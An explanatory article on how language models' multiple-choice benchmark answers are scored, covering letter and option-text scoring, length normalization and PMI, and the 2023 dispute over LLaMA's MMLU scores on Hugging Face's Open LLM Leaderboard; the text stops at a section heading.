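# How multiple-choice answers from language models are scored, and how option order biases the result

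## What has to be decided before a model's multiple-choice answer can be scored?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of options and a key that gives the correct one. Researchers use them to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly because marking is easy to automate. A program checks each choice against the key and reports accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the choice was correct. A person taking the test ticks a box, but a language model outputs probabilities for pieces of text and, if a program keeps running it, whole sentences, so scoring it requires a rule that turns this output into right or wrong. The full rule is the scoring protocol, and the software that builds the prompts, queries the model and applies the protocol is the harness. The questions and the key don't specify either one,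 so the same model can get different scores on the same test.

### From a prompt to written text

A language model takes a string of text, the prompt, as input. Its tokenizer, a small program, splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. An evaluator can therefore look up the probability that any given token comes next, as *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains. This works even for tokens that the model would hardly ever write.

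A language model writes its response one token at a time. The software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a stop marker or the response reaches a length limit. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, and a higher temperature setting increases the chance of drawing less probable ones. Two sampled runs on the same question can give different answers, so Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, advises evaluators to record the whole configuration, including the random seed and the maximum length.

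The probability of each letter depends on all the text before it, so the letters may rank differently straight after "Answer:" than after "Answer: The answer is". A space before the letter can also matter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, note that most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two separate tokens. A harness that looks up the wrong token for "A" still gets a valid probability, but not the one the evaluator meant to measure. OLMES puts a space before every option label so that the label in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token.

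### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

What comes after "Answer:" depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. After a test question, it may well produce a letter, but it could also produce a sentence or another test question, since any of these can follow a question in a document.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to respond to requests, typically on example responses and on comparisons between better and worse ones. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called the reasoning or thinking trace, before its final answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family from the Allen Institute for AI that includes a base model (Olmo 3 Base), an instruction-tuned model that responds without a thinking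 trace (Olmo 3 Instruct), and a reasoning model that produces the trace first (Olmo 3 Think).

Instruction-tuned models are trained on text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and a chat template puts the same markers around a prompt. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, documents that its widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness drops the space it otherwise puts before the answer when the template is switched on, because the template already handles the spacing. Instruction-tuned models also tend to answer conversationally. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang report that when they ran Claude 3 through HELM, Stanford's harness, it responded in complete sentences instead of a single letter, so they had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

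The mismatch is even larger with a reasoning model. The first token of its output normally begins the reasoning trace, perhaps hundreds of tokens before any choice appears, so scoring only that token reveals very little about the model's answer.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

The prompt can make a model more likely to answer in a form that can be read and scored. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, established the usual terms. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction and the question, with no worked examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example with its answer, and a few-shot prompt adds several. The examples are only more text for the model to condition on, and they don't change its weights, the numbers set by training. Evaluators often use five examples for multiple-choice tests. The examples show the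 format as well as the task. After five questions that each end in "Answer:" and a bare letter, the model is much more likely to continue with a bare letter.

Chain-of-thought prompting is meant to make the model write out its working as well as its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a simple arithmetic problem about tennis balls. In the standard prompt, the example answer gives only the result, 11. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the example answer first works out that two cans of three balls make six, adds the five balls Roger already had, and then gives the result. The model tends to follow the same pattern on the next question. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can have the same effect without examples. Either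 way, the model's choice comes at the end of a passage of text, and the harness has to find it there. A reasoning model is trained to produce such a passage even without being prompted for one.

### The benchmarks

Most work on scoring protocols uses a handful of tests. Their chance scores differ, so an accuracy means little unless the reader knows the chance score for that test. For example, 30% is barely better than guessing when each question has four options, but about three times the chance score when each has ten.

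| Benchmark | Subject matter | Questions | Options | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law | 15,908, of which about 14,000 form the test set | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 broader fields, with more reasoning | 12,032 | Up to 10, on average 9.47 | Slightly above 10% |
| ARC | School science, grades 3 to 9 | 7,787 (2,590 Challenge, 5,197 Easy) | 3 to 5, nearly always 4 | About 25% |
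| GPQA Diamond | Expert-written biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | 4 | 25% |

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark and a protocol for scoring it. Every prompt ends with "Answer: ", and the prediction is whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" the model gives the highest probability. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder successor to MMLU. It removed questions that most of a panel of small models could already answer, raised the number of options to as many as ten, and made chain-of-thought prompting with five examples the default.

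Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, limited the Challenge set of ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, to questions that two simple algorithms, one based on text search and one on word co-occurrence, both got wrong. ARC predates the practice of prompting language models, and Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, list it among the benchmarks that practitioners had to adapt for prompting without an original implementation to copy. GPQA Diamond is the most selective part of a larger set of difficult science questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

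### One output, three recorded answers

Gu and colleagues illustrate the multiple-choice format with an easy ARC question that asks what Earth's core is mainly made of. The options are (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz, and the correct answer is B. Suppose the prompt lists the question and the four labelled options and ends with "Answer:". Suppose also that a model gives these invented probabilities for the next token: 0.45 for "The", 0.20 for "A", 0.12 for "B", less than 0.12 each for "C" and "D", and the remainder spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the model generates text with greedy decoding, it writes "The answer is B".

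| Protocol | What the harness reads | Recorded answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | The probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:" | A | Wrong |
| First-token extraction with exact match | The first generated token, "The" | No valid answer | No credit |
| Free-text parsing | The written sentence, searched for a letter after "answer is" | B | Right |

Letter scoring picks the most likely of the four letters, even if another token, such as "The", is more likely. Exact match requires the generated token to be one of the letters, so "The" does not match. Free-text parsing lets the model finish its response and then extracts the choice, here with a pattern-matching rule, though a second language model can also do this.

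A beats B in the first row but B appears in the third because the figures 0.20 and 0.12 are for responses that open with a bare letter, and this model's greedy response does not. After writing "The answer is", the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and in this example B leads. Letter scoring therefore compares two continuations that the model would not have written. It may still be a good measurement, and for a base model that rarely writes a usable answer it may be the only practical one, but the recorded A is not what a user would have read on the screen.

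Hugging Face gave a similar invented example, in which "Zygote" was the most likely next token, when explaining why Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on its Open LLM Leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. A few-shot prompt would probably reduce the problem in both cases, because examples that end in just a letter make "The" and "Zygote" less likely.

### The evaluator's decisions

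The evaluator first has to decide what the prompt shows. Gu and colleagues found that published variants differ even in small details, such as whether they use "Question:" or "Q:" and whether a general instruction comes first. The evaluator also chooses how many worked examples to include and what they contain. OLMES uses five hand-picked examples whose answers cover the letters evenly, to avoid, say, four As and one B. A larger choice is whether to list the options at all. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness puts the text of each option after "Answer:" in turn and compares how probable the texts are. Labels and order then have no effect, because the model never receives a list. The drawback is that an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the other options.

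If the prompt lists the options, they need labels and an order. The labels can be "A." or "(A)", and some of the ARC questions came with the numerals (1) to (4). A dataset may store an order, which the evaluator can keep or change. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) keeps the original order for MMLU-Pro. For GPQA Diamond, *Infant Agent* (2024), a paper on a tool-using system, shuffles the one correct and three incorrect answers at random. Two groups that shuffle separately will often put the correct answer to the same question under different letters. This can affect the score because many models show selection bias, a tendency to choose certain letters or positions whatever they contain.

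The evaluator next has to decide which output to read. Besides the three protocols in the table, there is option-text scoring, which compares the probabilities of the options' full texts and works with or without a list of options in the prompt. Any protocol that compares probabilities needs access to them, usually as log-probabilities (their logarithms), and Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces withhold these or limit them severely. Mai and Liang give this as their reason for having HELM read the generated letter. Biderman and colleagues recommend probabilities for small or base models, which may rank the options sensibly without being able to write a decent response. Written responses are closer to how people use a chatbot, but they require the evaluator to fix the decoding settings as well.

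The last decision is how to treat responses in which the harness finds no answer. Letter scoring and option-text scoring always return some option, so this happens only with written text, and how often depends on how permissive the harness's extraction rules are. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both a strict and a flexible extraction function to reasoned answers on ARC-Challenge. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a longer procedure for MMLU-Pro. Its prompt tells the model to finish with "The answer is (X)", but the parser first looks for a letter at the start of any of the last five lines, then for "answer is" with a letter, then for several looser forms, and finally accepts any letter followed by a delimiter. The parser has to explicitly exclude the phrase "A: Let's think step by step", in which the A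 stands for "answer".

In MMLU-Pro's own protocol, Wang and colleagues try two patterns to extract the answer from a response and, if both fail, pick an option at random. A model whose responses all matched neither pattern would therefore still score around 10%, but it would score zero if missing answers were marked wrong.

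## Why did the same models get different MMLU scores on public leaderboards?

On 24 February 2023, Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of openly available language models. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported an MMLU accuracy of 63.4% for the largest version, LLaMA-65B, which has 65 billion weights. A few months later, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, gave LLaMA-65B a score almost 15 percentage points lower and ranked it below Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The leaderboard used the EleutherAI harness to run MMLU, one of its four benchmarks.

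### Users question the score

In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, one user had run LLaMA through Stanford's HELM and got a score close to the one in the LLaMA paper. Another complained that Meta mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them. The person who had run MMLU for Meta then posted the format, which was the question, four lettered options and "Answer:", with a blank line between worked examples. He also described two sources of variation not visible in a prompt template. Results differed slightly from run to run, possibly because of how graphics processors handle parallel work. Five worked examples and a long question could also exceed the input length limit, in which case his code cut text from the beginning, so the limit affected the score.

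A developer of the EleutherAI harness identified the main difference between its scoring and Meta's. For a sample question whose correct option was "B. 4", Meta's set-up treated the letter "B" as the correct continuation, while the harness used the option's text, "4". One user thought this hardly mattered, since every model was scored the same way and their ranking wouldn't change. The developer agreed that it shouldn't matter, but added that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks."

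By June 2023, well-known researchers were publicly asking the same question. Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* named Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Yao Fu, who had run MMLU himself, among them. In another forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that Fu had measured about 63% for LLaMA-65B and only 49% for Falcon-40B. Hugging Face replied that Fu's code departed from the original protocol because it let the models write their answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the options.

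### Three implementations of one benchmark

Hugging Face then ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU: UC Berkeley's original code, the HELM version, and the January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness, which had produced the leaderboard's first numbers. All three used the same questions and five worked examples.

The prompts differed only slightly. The original implementation and HELM began with a line saying that multiple-choice questions on the subject would follow, but the EleutherAI harness left that line out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and the harness also put "Choices:" before the options. The worked examples could also come in a different order, which Hugging Face mentioned as a possible cause but did not investigate.

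The scoring rules differed much more. One question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and the correct option, A, is "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism". The original code used letter scoring. HELM gave credit only if the model generated the letter "A". The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the four whole lines, each made up of a letter and its option text. Under the harness's rule, a model could lose the point because it gave the wording of option A a low probability, even if "A" was its most probable letter.

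| Model | Original: compares four letters | HELM: letter as generated text | EleutherAI harness, January 2023: letter plus option text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B only under the EleutherAI harness, by 3.9 points. It trailed by 7.8 points under the original code and by 6.6 under HELM, and it also fell behind LLaMA-30B under both. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older EleutherAI model at the bottom of the table, scored close to the chance level of 25% under the original code and HELM but reached 33.3% under the EleutherAI harness. The eight models' scores spanned about 19 points under the harness, compared with 38 under the original code, and the models ranked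 in a different order, so the forum user was wrong to argue that their relative positions would stay the same.

The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models, even though HELM gave no credit when a model's most likely word was not a letter. This is probably because the five worked examples make a bare letter the most likely continuation, so both rules pick the same letter.

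Hugging Face gave LLaMA-65B's published score as 63.7%, but that was its own HELM result. The paper's figure was 63.4%, a tiny difference next to the 15-point gap. Hugging Face also considered whether to prefer the implementation with the highest average score, to bring out as much of the models' ability as possible, and said this would favour the original code. On its own figures for the eight models, however, HELM's average is slightly higher (42.6% against 42.3%). Hugging Face had a more substantial doubt about letter scoring, which may help weak models too much because it limits them to four permitted answers.

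Readers disagreed about HELM's rule in thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*, the comment thread for the article. One called the rule broken because most chatbots answer conversationally and rarely begin with a bare letter. Another preferred it because it was realistic, arguing that a model should get no credit for an answer it would never give in a chat. The second reader also suggested averaging the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so that a narrow preference for the right option would score lower than a confident one.

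### The whitespace problem

A fault in the EleutherAI harness had also lowered LLaMA's scores. To compute the probability of an answer, a harness turns the prompt and the answer into tokens and must track where the prompt ends. If it tokenizes the two separately and joins them, a tokenizer with unusual rules for spaces may produce different tokens than it would for the whole text. The model then assigns the answer a low probability because it would not normally write it in that form. In the thread on LLaMA's MMLU results, a user traced the problem to how the harness encoded the prompt and the continuation, but couldn't see why it affected only LLaMA models. Hugging Face explained in *Score gap in arc challenge* that LLaMA models handle whitespace tokens differently, so the old version of the harness had "handicapped" them.

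Scores on ARC-Challenge show that this fault was separate from the dispute over letters and option texts in MMLU. The leaderboard listed a LLaMA-based model, llama-30b-instruct-2048, at 58.3%, but its developers got 65.2% when they ran a newer version of the harness. The owner of two other LLaMA-based models reported gaps of 6 to 7 points. Nobody had changed the scoring rule for ARC, so the correction to MMLU cannot explain these gaps. When Hugging Face re-ran llama-30b-instruct-2048, it got 62.0% from the raw probabilities of the options and 64.9% after adjusting for their length. The two sides agreed that their results matched only after the developers confirmed that their 65.2% was the adjusted score.

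It is harder to say how much each cause contributed to LLaMA's low MMLU score. A forum user credited the tokenization fix with lifting LLaMA-65B to 63.7%, but another linked two changes to the harness and reported normal scores after EleutherAI had merged both. In an early test of the corrected MMLU task, LLaMA-13B scored exactly the paper's 46.9%, up from 37.7% with the old harness. LLaMA-7B scored 32.2%, still short of the paper's 35.1%. In the table, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B had fairly similar scores under the original code, but under the EleutherAI harness LLaMA-30B lost 12.7 points and Falcon-40B only 3.1. The whitespace fault may explain part of this difference, although the models also differ in many other ways.

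The scoring rule alone can produce a gap this large. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the EleutherAI harness, later ran MMLU both ways with no worked examples. Mistral-7B, a newer model, scored 58.6% when they compared letters and 48.3% when they compared option texts. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher with option texts, at 27.6% versus 24.5% with letters, as it had in Hugging Face's test. A model that has not learned to connect an answer with its letter can still assign the right text a higher probability than the others, which gives weak models some advantage under option-text scoring.

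### The correction and the re-runs

Hugging Face kept using the EleutherAI harness instead of writing its own code. A contributor had meanwhile changed the harness's MMLU task to compare letters, as the original implementation did, and Hugging Face re-ran the models with the new version.

The re-runs did not go smoothly. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user asked for the exact version of the harness, ran LLaMA-7B with it and got 35.6%. The leaderboard had shown 38.3% before the entry disappeared. Hugging Face replied that it was looking into a small discrepancy for LLaMA models. On 19 July 2023, it announced in the comment thread that it was re-running all LLaMA-based models.

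Meta had just released Llama 2, which appeared on the leaderboard immediately while many models built on the first LLaMA were missing. In *Where did all of the Llama-1-65b fine tunings go???*, users accused Hugging Face of favouring Meta and demanded a retraction. Hugging Face answered that it had removed the older models because of the tokenization problem, and that it had worked with Meta to prepare the Llama 2 scores in time for the release. Some of the implausible scores had a different cause. Two versions of WizardLM-13B had an average of 31.6, over 20 points below copies of the same model. Hugging Face found that people had submitted many of the Wizard models as complete sets of weights when the files contained only differences from LLaMA's weights. The harness had probably run those differences as if they were a full model, so changing the scoring rule would not have fixed the scores.

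The leaderboard still differed from the original code in how it combined MMLU's 57 subjects. Hugging Face confirmed, in reply to a user, that it took a simple average of the subject accuracies, which gives a small subject as much weight as a large one. Biderman and colleagues consider this incorrect for MMLU. They count every question equally, and they note that the choice of averaging method can shift a score by several percentage points. Evaluators often don't report which method they used, so a reader has to work it out from the subject scores, if those are available.

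### Stanford re-runs the developers' scores

The 2023 dispute concerned models that anyone could download and retest. For models that companies offer only through an interface, the public often had only the developer's figure. Mai and Liang set up Stanford's HELM MMLU leaderboard in 2024 because these figures were hard to compare. Their main example was Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, which compared that model's 90.04% with GPT-4's reported 86.4%. GPT-4's score came from an ordinary five-shot prompt, while Google used "uncertainty routing", in which the model writes many chains of thought and the evaluator takes the majority answer if enough of them agree. Under conditions similar to GPT-4's, with an ordinary five-shot prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

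For their own leaderboard, Mai and Liang ran the full test set for all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, and took the letter the model generated as its answer. HELM Lite, another Stanford leaderboard, covers only five of the subjects, so Stanford publishes two different MMLU scores for some models.

Mai and Liang could not keep the prompt identical for Claude. Anthropic's interface rejected any Claude 2 prompt that did not follow its "Human/Assistant" format, so they rewrote the prompts to fit. The other exception was the extra instruction for Claude 3. Some departures are hard to avoid when models require different kinds of input. Mai and Liang published every raw prompt and prediction so that others could check their work.

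Their scores were often close to the developers' own. Of the 25 models, 18 came within 2 percentage points, and the largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1. The direction of the gaps is more revealing:

| Model | Developer's score | HELM score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
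| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 (72B) | 77.5% | 77.4% | −0.1 |
| Gemma (7B) | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |

All eight models available only through an API scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher, and the average difference was +0.5 points. These differences changed some comparisons. Claude 2.1 was a point ahead of Qwen1.5-72B by the developers' figures, but almost four points behind on HELM.

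The companies may have reported higher scores than HELM because they used prompts that suited their models better. OpenAI and Google had also tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders could not use. Models trained for conversation may also do worse when the prompt is a bare list of worked examples. The HELM results cannot separate these explanations, and they are not enough to conclude that the companies inflated their scores. Independent evaluators also disagreed with each other. A third group had measured Gemini Pro at 65.2%, well below both Google's 71.8% and HELM's 70.0%.

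### OpenCompass and the EleutherAI harness

Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, compared scoring rules again, this time using OpenCompass, another open-source harness, alongside the EleutherAI harness. They tested Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag (everyday situations), MedQA (medical board exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). OpenCompass compared the probabilities of the letters. For the EleutherAI harness, they calculated the probability of each letter together with its option text as a raw total, per token and per character. Each model therefore had up to four accuracies on the same questions.

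All four models' accuracies differed between the two harnesses, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute most such differences to how the software selects the final answer. Their experiment is cleaner than Hugging Face's in one respect, because the whitespace fault had been publicly known for a year. But it is further from normal practice, because they gave the models no worked examples, rather than the usual five. The EleutherAI harness had also switched its standard MMLU task to letters in 2023, so the comparison is a better guide to option-text scoring than to the results of running that task in 2024.

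### What became of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face had used one fixed version of the EleutherAI harness for the whole leaderboard to test all models the same way. EleutherAI kept changing the harness, so people who ran newer versions got results that no longer matched the leaderboard's. In June 2024 Hugging Face released a second version of the leaderboard, which replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that MMLU had become too easy and contained errors, and that some models had probably been trained on benchmark questions. Hugging Face and EleutherAI also checked the code for each benchmark by hand, corrected inconsistent worked examples and added support for chat templates.

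The new leaderboard changed the scale as well. It set the chance score to 0 and a perfect score to 100, using the formula

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}.$$

Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a normalized score of 4.92 on GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 28.7%, whereas an accuracy of 4.92% would be far worse than guessing on a four-option test. A reader who compared the normalized score with an ordinary accuracy from a developer's report would badly misjudge the model.

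The second version of the leaderboard also had marking errors. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected correct answers to mathematics problems over their formatting. The average score on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The models had written answers to open questions, so option letters and option order did not cause these errors.

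In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired". The company's evaluation team now lists it among the archived projects on its *OpenEvals* page, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023. The alternatives burtenshaw recommended mostly measure other things, such as vision, the ability to act as an agent, or which chatbots people prefer. One user complained in reply that small developers had lost the place where they could compare their models with everyone else's.

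### How evaluators document scores in 2025 and 2026

Only some reports, such as the LFM2 Technical Report of 2025 and the 2026 comparison of EngGPT2 with other models, explain how the harness extracted answers, so that readers can tell what counted as an answer. These details were missing in the LLaMA dispute.

No common standard requires developers to provide this much, and Biderman and colleagues describe how outsiders have had to infer protocols from the scores. In their tests on ARC-Challenge, Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% when the prompt left out the options and 81.3% when the prompt listed them and the harness compared letters. Only the second kind of prompt gave results consistent with Mistral AI's published figures. They infer that the developers of Mistral, Mixtral and Llama used such prompts for ARC, which they consider reasonable, but they could not find this choice documented in the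 technical reports. Anyone who tried to reproduce Mixtral's score with the first kind of prompt would have been more than 20 points off without knowing why.

Even a full description of the protocol may not be enough to reproduce a score for a model available only through an interface. If the company withholds log-probabilities, outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation that depends on them, and many independent researchers can't afford to test models through a paid interface. Biderman and colleagues criticize the field for letting developers evaluate their own models.

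An adequate record also has to be detailed enough to show how the space between "Answer:" and the letter was handled. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2025) found that this choice can still change which model ranks first, two years after whitespace had distorted LLaMA's scores. Two evaluators could publish the same prompt, worked examples and scoring rule and still disagree about the best model, because one attached the space to the letter and the other left it at the end of the prompt.

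## How does log-probability scoring pick an answer?

Letter scoring and option-text scoring both record the most probable of the permitted answers, without the model writing anything. With option texts, the evaluator also has to decide whether to adjust for the length or rarity of the wording, which can change the recorded answer.

### From token probabilities to a choice

Letter scoring has the simplest formula. If $x$ is the prompt, with the question and the labelled options, and $L_i$ is the letter of option $i$, the recorded choice is

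$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i P(L_i \mid x).$$

Each answer letter is a single token, so one run of the model gives the probabilities of all the letters, and there are no differences in length to correct for.

Option-text scoring has to deal with several tokens per option. Suppose option $i$ consists of the tokens $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,T_i}$. The harness puts them after the prompt and adds up their log-probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the option's earlier tokens:

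$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,t-1}).$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so $S_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this text next. Raw-sum scoring picks the option with the highest $S_i$.

A log-probability is never above zero, so every extra token lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged. This favours short options. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, give the example of "(0,0)" competing with "no stationary points". The usual remedy is to divide by the option's length, either in tokens or in characters ($C_i$):

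$$\frac{S_i}{T_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{S_i}{C_i}.$$

The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, so two models may divide the same option's summed log-probability by different numbers. The number of characters is the same for every model, provided that evaluators agree on what to count. Gu and colleagues specify that the space before the option is included. Dividing by either number improves the scores of some long options that end in predictable words, such as "States of America" after "United", because these words hardly lower the sum but count fully towards the length.

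Length is not the only reason why a correct option can have a low probability. Its wording may simply be rare. To correct for this, the harness also computes the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt $u$ that leaves out the question, such as "Answer:", and subtracts it:

$$\text{PMI}_i = \log \frac{P(a_i \mid x)}{P(a_i \mid u)} = S_i - \log P(a_i \mid u).$$

The result, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the option's probability relative to its probability without the question.

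An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. The question is what powers the Sun, and the options are "Fire", "The burning of coal and gas" and "Nuclear fusion".

| | Fire | The burning of coal and gas | Nuclear fusion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 6 | 2 | |
| Characters, with the leading space | 5 | 28 | 15 | |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.0 | −7.2 | −3.6 | Fire |
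| Mean per token | −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.8 | The burning of coal and gas |
| Mean per character | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.24 | Nuclear fusion |
| Log-probability without the question | −2.5 | −9.0 | −7.6 | |
| Difference (PMI) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | Nuclear fusion |

"Fire" has the highest raw sum because it is a single common word. Dividing by the number of tokens puts the coal option first, because each of its six tokens is fairly predictable. PMI picks "Nuclear fusion" because the question makes it about 55 times ($e^{4.0}$) as probable as it is without the question, compared with about 1.6 times for "Fire". Dividing by the number of characters also picks "Nuclear fusion", but by a small margin. An evaluator could therefore report any of the three options as the model's answer from the same set of probabilities.

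### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) did much to popularize PMI with *Surface Form Competition*. They argued that option-text scoring underestimates models because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability, a problem that has little to do with length. Their example, from the everyday-reasoning test CommonsenseQA, asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that understands the question may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" means nearly the same thing but gets only a small share, so "puddle" can score higher.

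This is called surface form competition. Different wordings of the same answer split the probability, and the benchmark counts only the wording it lists. In another example from the paper, the question is which North American nation is the most populous. GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada", but it scores "Canada" higher if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

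Dividing by length does not directly correct for rare wording, because a rare wording can be as short as a common one. PMI does, because a rare wording is also improbable without the question. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of the probability without the question varied wildly when there was no context, because language models aren't trained to score isolated fragments. They instead used a short neutral prompt typical of the task, such as "because" for questions about causes, and called the result domain-conditional PMI.

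They tested it on 16 sets of questions without worked examples and without showing the model the options. For the largest GPT-3 model, PMI was the best rule or tied for best on 62.5% of the sets, but the exceptions were large:

| Benchmark (GPT-3, 175 billion weights) | Options without the question | Raw sum | Mean per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
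| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The first column of scores, which shows how often the correct option is the most probable one when the model hasn't seen the question, helps explain the others. On OpenBookQA this happens far less often than the 25% expected by chance, so the wrong options start with an advantage, which PMI removes. On HellaSwag, the correct option is often the most probable even without the question. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings, and Holtzman and colleagues found that many were on topic but strange in themselves. Strange text is improbable with or without the question, so PMI cancels out the evidence that these endings are wrong. They explain ARC-Easy in a similar way, by stock phrases that are likely in any context.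 The pattern is only a rough guide, since PMI won on COPA, a test of causes and effects, even though the options alone scored slightly above chance.

COPA also allowed a more direct test of the theory. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Holtzman and colleagues put each explanation first and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after it, rather than the probability of the explanation itself. The measured words are then the same for both options, so different wordings can't compete for probability. For this question, rewording "it was 3 AM" as "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original order, but both versions gave about −12 in the reversed order.

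They conclude that competition is the main reason the raw sum does worse than PMI. Their accuracies on the full COPA dataset support this only in part. Reversing the order improved raw-sum accuracy for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the two largest. They explain PMI's better results on the original version by suggesting that the reversed sentences may be less natural, so the reversal may have changed more than the competition.

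They also suggest that dividing by the number of tokens may work for much the same reason as PMI. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so an option with more tokens is also less probable regardless of the question. If so, the token count is a crude estimate of rarity that doesn't require a second run of the model.

### More probability on the options, but not always more correct answers

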